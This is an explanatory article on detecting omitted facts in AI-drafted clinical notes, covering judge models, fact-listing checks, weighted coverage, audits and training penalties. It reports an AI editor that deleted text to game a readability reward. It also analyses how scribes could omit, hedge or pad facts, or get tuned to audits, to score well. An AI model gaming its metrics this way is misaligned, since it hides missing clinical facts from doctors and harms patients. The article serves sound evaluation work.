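Language models can compare texts much faster than people, but early tests found them bad at noticing missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models original poems, number sequences and code changes, along with copies missing about a tenth of their lines, and asked for the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on F1, which combines precision with the share of missing lines found.

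Models found added lines far more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing any, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The researchers suspect that models miss omissions because attention, the mechanism a model uses to look up relevant words, has no words to look up in a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation. But adding the placeholders requires already knowing where the gaps are.

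*Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports much better results from a later rerun with Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, which scored 98.6% on the poems and 100% on the number sequences. It reached these scores only after the researchers split the work into smaller batches. On code it found 99.9% of the missing lines but scored 44.7%, because it listed about 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing.

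Models can therefore find deleted lines quite well when they have both versions. Checking a clinical note is harder because the note isn't a copy of the transcript, so the model also has to work out which omitted facts should have been included.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

The usual automatic check on a clinical note is a judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. In August 2026, Sebastian Fox and colleagues published a test of whether judges notice omissions. Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and the study recommends a method the team designed. The team has released its note pairs and prompts so that others can repeat the test.

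A model first listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. On consultations the researchers had written themselves, this step recovered 646 of 650 known facts. They used the lists to repair the reference notes, then made 500 pairs, each with a repaired note and a copy containing one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in 202.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because the notes repeat information. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the team's checks. The benchmark therefore also includes copies that still contain a fragment of the fact or a full second mention of it.

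The main score, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed copy below the intact note, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers tried eight judge designs, varying whether the judge checked completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The table shows three of the designs.

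| Judge | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, one verdict | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, eight verdicts | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, eight scores | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns matter more in practice, since a hospital has only one version of each note. The judge in the middle row catches many omissions but also flags about a third of the complete notes.

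Asking a judge eight times instead of once raised the paired score on omissions by only 0.01 to 0.05. Rewording the instructions didn't help much either. Deleting the instruction that "omissions are NOT errors" from the prompt for Composo's judge lowered the share of omissions it caught from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling the judge to report omissions raised that share to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

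These results come from judges that had to answer without reasoning first. On a subset of the pairs, letting one judge reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini model with an ordinary prompt flagged about 20% of the notes that had an omission and at most 3.6% of complete ones. Judges therefore seem able to detect some omissions, but with either change they were still much better at finding false statements.

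### Listing the facts, then checking each one

Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for. Their method replaces it with many small questions:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per visit.
2. A second pass removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
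3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact in full, in part or not at all.
4. Software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the knee visit, the list would include "one black stool last week". The model then only has to check whether the note contains that statement, which is much easier than generating it.

This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical in the benchmark. Each flag includes the missing fact, so a doctor can check it quickly.

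The same procedure works in a single call to a model. Its prompt came from a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score better. None of the rewrites improved detection at first, but one included an instruction to list the facts and then check them, which the judge couldn't follow without room to reason. With that room, the judge caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and flagged 6.2% of complete notes, by majority vote over three runs. A call costs about $0.05, versus $0.45 a note for the separate steps, but it returns only a score and doesn't name the missing fact.

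Most of the improvement comes from checking the facts one at a time. When an ordinary judge was given the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired score rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. The paired score reached 0.79 with separate verdicts on the facts in a similar list.

How the software combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. One missing fact among 38 barely changes an average, so complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. In one test, a cutoff on this average caught 7.6% of notes with an omission, while flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

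Suppose a hospital runs both methods on 1,000 notes, 150 of which have an omission:

| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | Incomplete notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 37 | 23 | 113 |
| Single call | 55 | 53 | 95 |

Neither method would make it safe for doctors to stop looking for gaps, but they could help a hospital compare scribes. If one scribe omits something from 10% of its notes and another from 30%, the separate steps would flag about 4.9% of the first scribe's notes and 9.3% of the second's, as long as the method works equally well on both.

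That condition may not hold. If a fact left out of one part of the note appears elsewhere in it, both methods nearly always miss the omission. Of 57 such cases, the separate steps caught none and the single call caught four. A note that includes the black stool in the history but omits it from the reasons for stopping ibuprofen would therefore look complete.

The rates also changed on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in *One note in three*. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of notes in which the reviewers had upheld no error. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of the same two groups. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the strict reviewers had rejected. After the researchers reset the single call's threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of those with no upheld error, so a hospital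 would have to calibrate the method on its own notes.

It is also unclear whether outside clinicians would agree about the omissions. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the new method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which result came from which, and agreed with the new method every time. But the physician was one of the study's authors, and nobody independent has labeled the benchmark's omissions.

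### Weighting facts without rewarding padding

Listing facts to find omissions isn't new. Fox and colleagues trace their approach to MED-OMIT, a 2023 method for medical summaries that also weighted facts by importance. A simple way to do this is:

> weighted coverage = total weight of the facts present / total weight of all needed facts

If the black stool has a weight of 3 and the other four facts from the knee visit each have a weight of 1, a note that omits only the stool has a weighted coverage of 4/7, or 57%. A note that omits only the blood count has a weighted coverage of 6/7, or 86%, though both notes contain four of the five facts.

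The weights need written criteria. When two models graded the importance of the same details without them, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two graders who followed written criteria reached 0.66, though that comparison used different models and a different set of details.

Rewarding coverage alone encourages padding, since a model could get full marks by copying out the entire original text. Fu and colleagues therefore used F1 in their benchmark. Rewarding a scribe for covering too long a list of facts also encourages padding. One simple checker in the Composo study listed about 62 facts per visit and flagged 98.7% of complete notes for lacking some of them.

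Asking a model to fill the gaps has a similar problem. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests this on lists of acceptable answers. Small models suggested about one addition per list even when nothing was missing. When two items were missing, the models found them only 10–15% of the time. More capable models were more likely to add items but no better at finding the missing ones.

The score also has to account for hedging. "Possible digestive changes recently" mentions the patient's symptom, so a checker that looks only for missing topics might accept it. *Beyond Omission* (2026) avoids this by sorting required information into separate categories, including omitted, incorrect and insufficient. In its comparison of three models in Bengali and English, the count of critical omissions did not differ between the languages, but coverage was clearly worse in Bengali for two of the models. A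 hospital that counted only omissions could similarly fail to notice that a scribe's notes had become vaguer.

### Partial remedies

Hospitals and developers can also adjust the measures they already have. Each of these changes exposes some strategies but leaves a way around it.

| Change | What it can expose | What can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Report insertions apart from deletions | Omissions that reviewers restore | Omitting facts that reviewers overlook, or wording them vaguely |
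| Track draft length | Templated brevity | Padding |
| Audit a random sample against recordings | Omission, hedging and templated brevity | Drafts tuned to a test set or to the auditors' habits |
| Penalize lost content in training | Large deletions | Small deletions and vague mentions |

Counting insertions separately is easy, and DeepScribe already does it internally. If a doctor adds "One black stool last week", the log shows five inserted words. If the draft said "Possible digestive changes recently", the same correction counts as four substitutions and one insertion, so most of it isn't counted as added text. The hospital could also check added text against the transcript. Added facts that appear in the transcript are omissions the doctor restored, and counting them gives a minimum number of omissions in the drafts.

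Draft length is best for detecting sudden changes. If notes for similar visits shrink from 200 words to 120 after an update, someone should find out what is missing. But losing the sentence about the stool would shorten a 200-word note by only 2.5%, and an added sentence of small talk could make up the difference.

Audits against recordings are the best of the four because they can find omissions that nobody corrected. Oleson describes a 2024 version at DeepScribe. A human scribe wrote a reference note for each of 100 test visits, colleagues checked it, and auditors compared the AI note with it item by item. The AI notes captured 90.2% of the items, but this figure counts a missing item only if the auditors judged its absence a major or critical risk.

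The company updated its test set only periodically. A vendor that repeatedly tunes a scribe on the same visits could raise its score without improving its notes on other visits, so a hospital should draw a new random sample for each audit. It should also keep its instructions to auditors fixed, since making them stricter or more lenient can greatly change the error rate.

Auditors should also listen to the audio. In one of DeepScribe's examples, the doctor said the patient should stop clonidine, a blood pressure drug, but the transcript had "client" in place of "clonidine". A list drawn from that transcript would probably lack the instruction, so a note that omitted it would pass.

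The sample also has to be large enough. If auditors find omissions in 15 of 100 notes, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 23%. With 60 of 400, the range narrows to about 12–19%. A small monthly audit can reveal a serious decline but not a gradual one.

### Penalties for lost content

Developers can also change what a system learns from. Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, trained an AI editor to revise essays, mostly by people learning English. They rewarded it for readable, fluent and grammatical text, and subtracted two penalties:

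> lost meaning = max(0, 0.85 − similarity of the new text to the old)
>
> lost length = max(0, 0.80 − new length / old length)

With the full reward, the edited texts kept 97% of their original length and their readability score improved by 10.1 points. Without the penalty for lost meaning, the editor cut texts to 55% of their length, and the score improved by 14.2 points, because deleting difficult material is an easy way to make a text more readable.

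This is good evidence that a penalty can stop large deletions, but it would do little to protect a single fact in a clinical note. The length penalty is zero until an edit removes more than a fifth of a paragraph, and the similarity score might hardly change when one symptom disappears. The penalties also compare the new text with the old one, so they don't help when the first draft already lacked the fact.

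A penalty based on the source record would avoid these problems. Take the earlier model, with a catch rate of 60%, an addition rate of 15% and 12 words per edit. Now add 10 points to a draft's cost for each needed fact that it omits or gets wrong, and count a fact marked "[confirm]" as present. The system should choose the option with the lowest cost:

| What the draft does | 40% chance of error, edits only | 40% chance of error, with penalty | 5% chance of error, edits only | 5% chance of error, with penalty |
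|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the fact | 2.88 | 6.88 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Leaves it out | 1.8 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 11.8 |
| States it, followed by "[confirm]" | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With the penalty, the system does best by stating the uncertain fact and asking the doctor to confirm it, instead of leaving it out. It still states the nearly certain fact without asking for confirmation. At these rates, asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 19%.

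The penalty has to cover wrong facts as well as missing ones. Otherwise, the uncertain fact would be penalized 2.88 if stated unmarked and 5.8 if marked, so the system would learn to guess.

The calculation also assumes a perfect checker. If the checker catches only a quarter of omissions, the average loss from leaving the fact out is 1.8 + 2.5 = 4.3, again less than the loss from marking it. A larger penalty would help, but training would then favor the kinds of omissions the checker misses, such as facts that appear only in passing in the note, under another heading.

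### A scorecard for two drafts

In another invented visit, a man has had a cough for two months and has lost 5 kg since May without trying. He takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day and is allergic to penicillin. The doctor replaces the lisinopril, which can cause a cough, with 50 mg of losartan a day, orders a chest X-ray, and asks him to return in four weeks. The note should include these seven facts.

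One scribe writes a fuller draft:

> Cough for two months. Takes lisinopril 20 mg daily. Allergic to penicillin. Lost 5 kg since May without trying. Replace lisinopril with losartan 50 mg daily. Order chest X-ray. Return in six weeks. Enjoys gardening.

Another writes a shorter one:

> Cough for two months. Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily. Some weight change. Replace lisinopril with losartan 50 mg daily. Order chest X-ray. Return in six weeks.

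Suppose the doctor corrects every wrong number and deletes the remark about gardening, but adds nothing. Weighted coverage gives the allergy, the weight loss and the new drug a weight of 3 each, and the other four facts a weight of 1 each.

| Measure | Fuller draft | Shorter draft |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 4 | 1 |
| Retained percentage | 88% | 96% |
| Words inserted by the doctor | 0 | 0 |
| Words in draft | 35 | 26 |
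| Wrong statements | 2 | 1 |
| Precision, counting vague statements as right | 5/8 (63%) | 5/6 (83%) |
| Coverage | 5/7 (71%) | 4/7 (57%) |
| Weighted coverage | 11/13 (85%) | 6/13 (46%) |
| Needed facts in the signed note | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

The shorter draft gets a quarter as many edits and has higher precision. But the signed note omits the penicillin allergy, and "some weight change" hides a symptom that, with a long cough, could point to lung cancer. Counting insertions separately doesn't reveal either problem, because the doctor added nothing to either draft.

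The fuller draft, though, gave the wrong dose of lisinopril and the wrong date for the next visit, and both errors would have been in the signed note if the doctor had missed them. A hospital should therefore measure both wrong statements and coverage, in the signed note as well as the draft.

Checking the same list against both versions also shows which problems reviewers fix. In this example, the doctor corrected all three wrong statements but restored neither the allergy nor the details of the weight loss. With several hundred audited notes, the hospital could calculate its own catch rate and addition rate, and use them to estimate how uncertain a fact must be before omitting it lowers the edit count.
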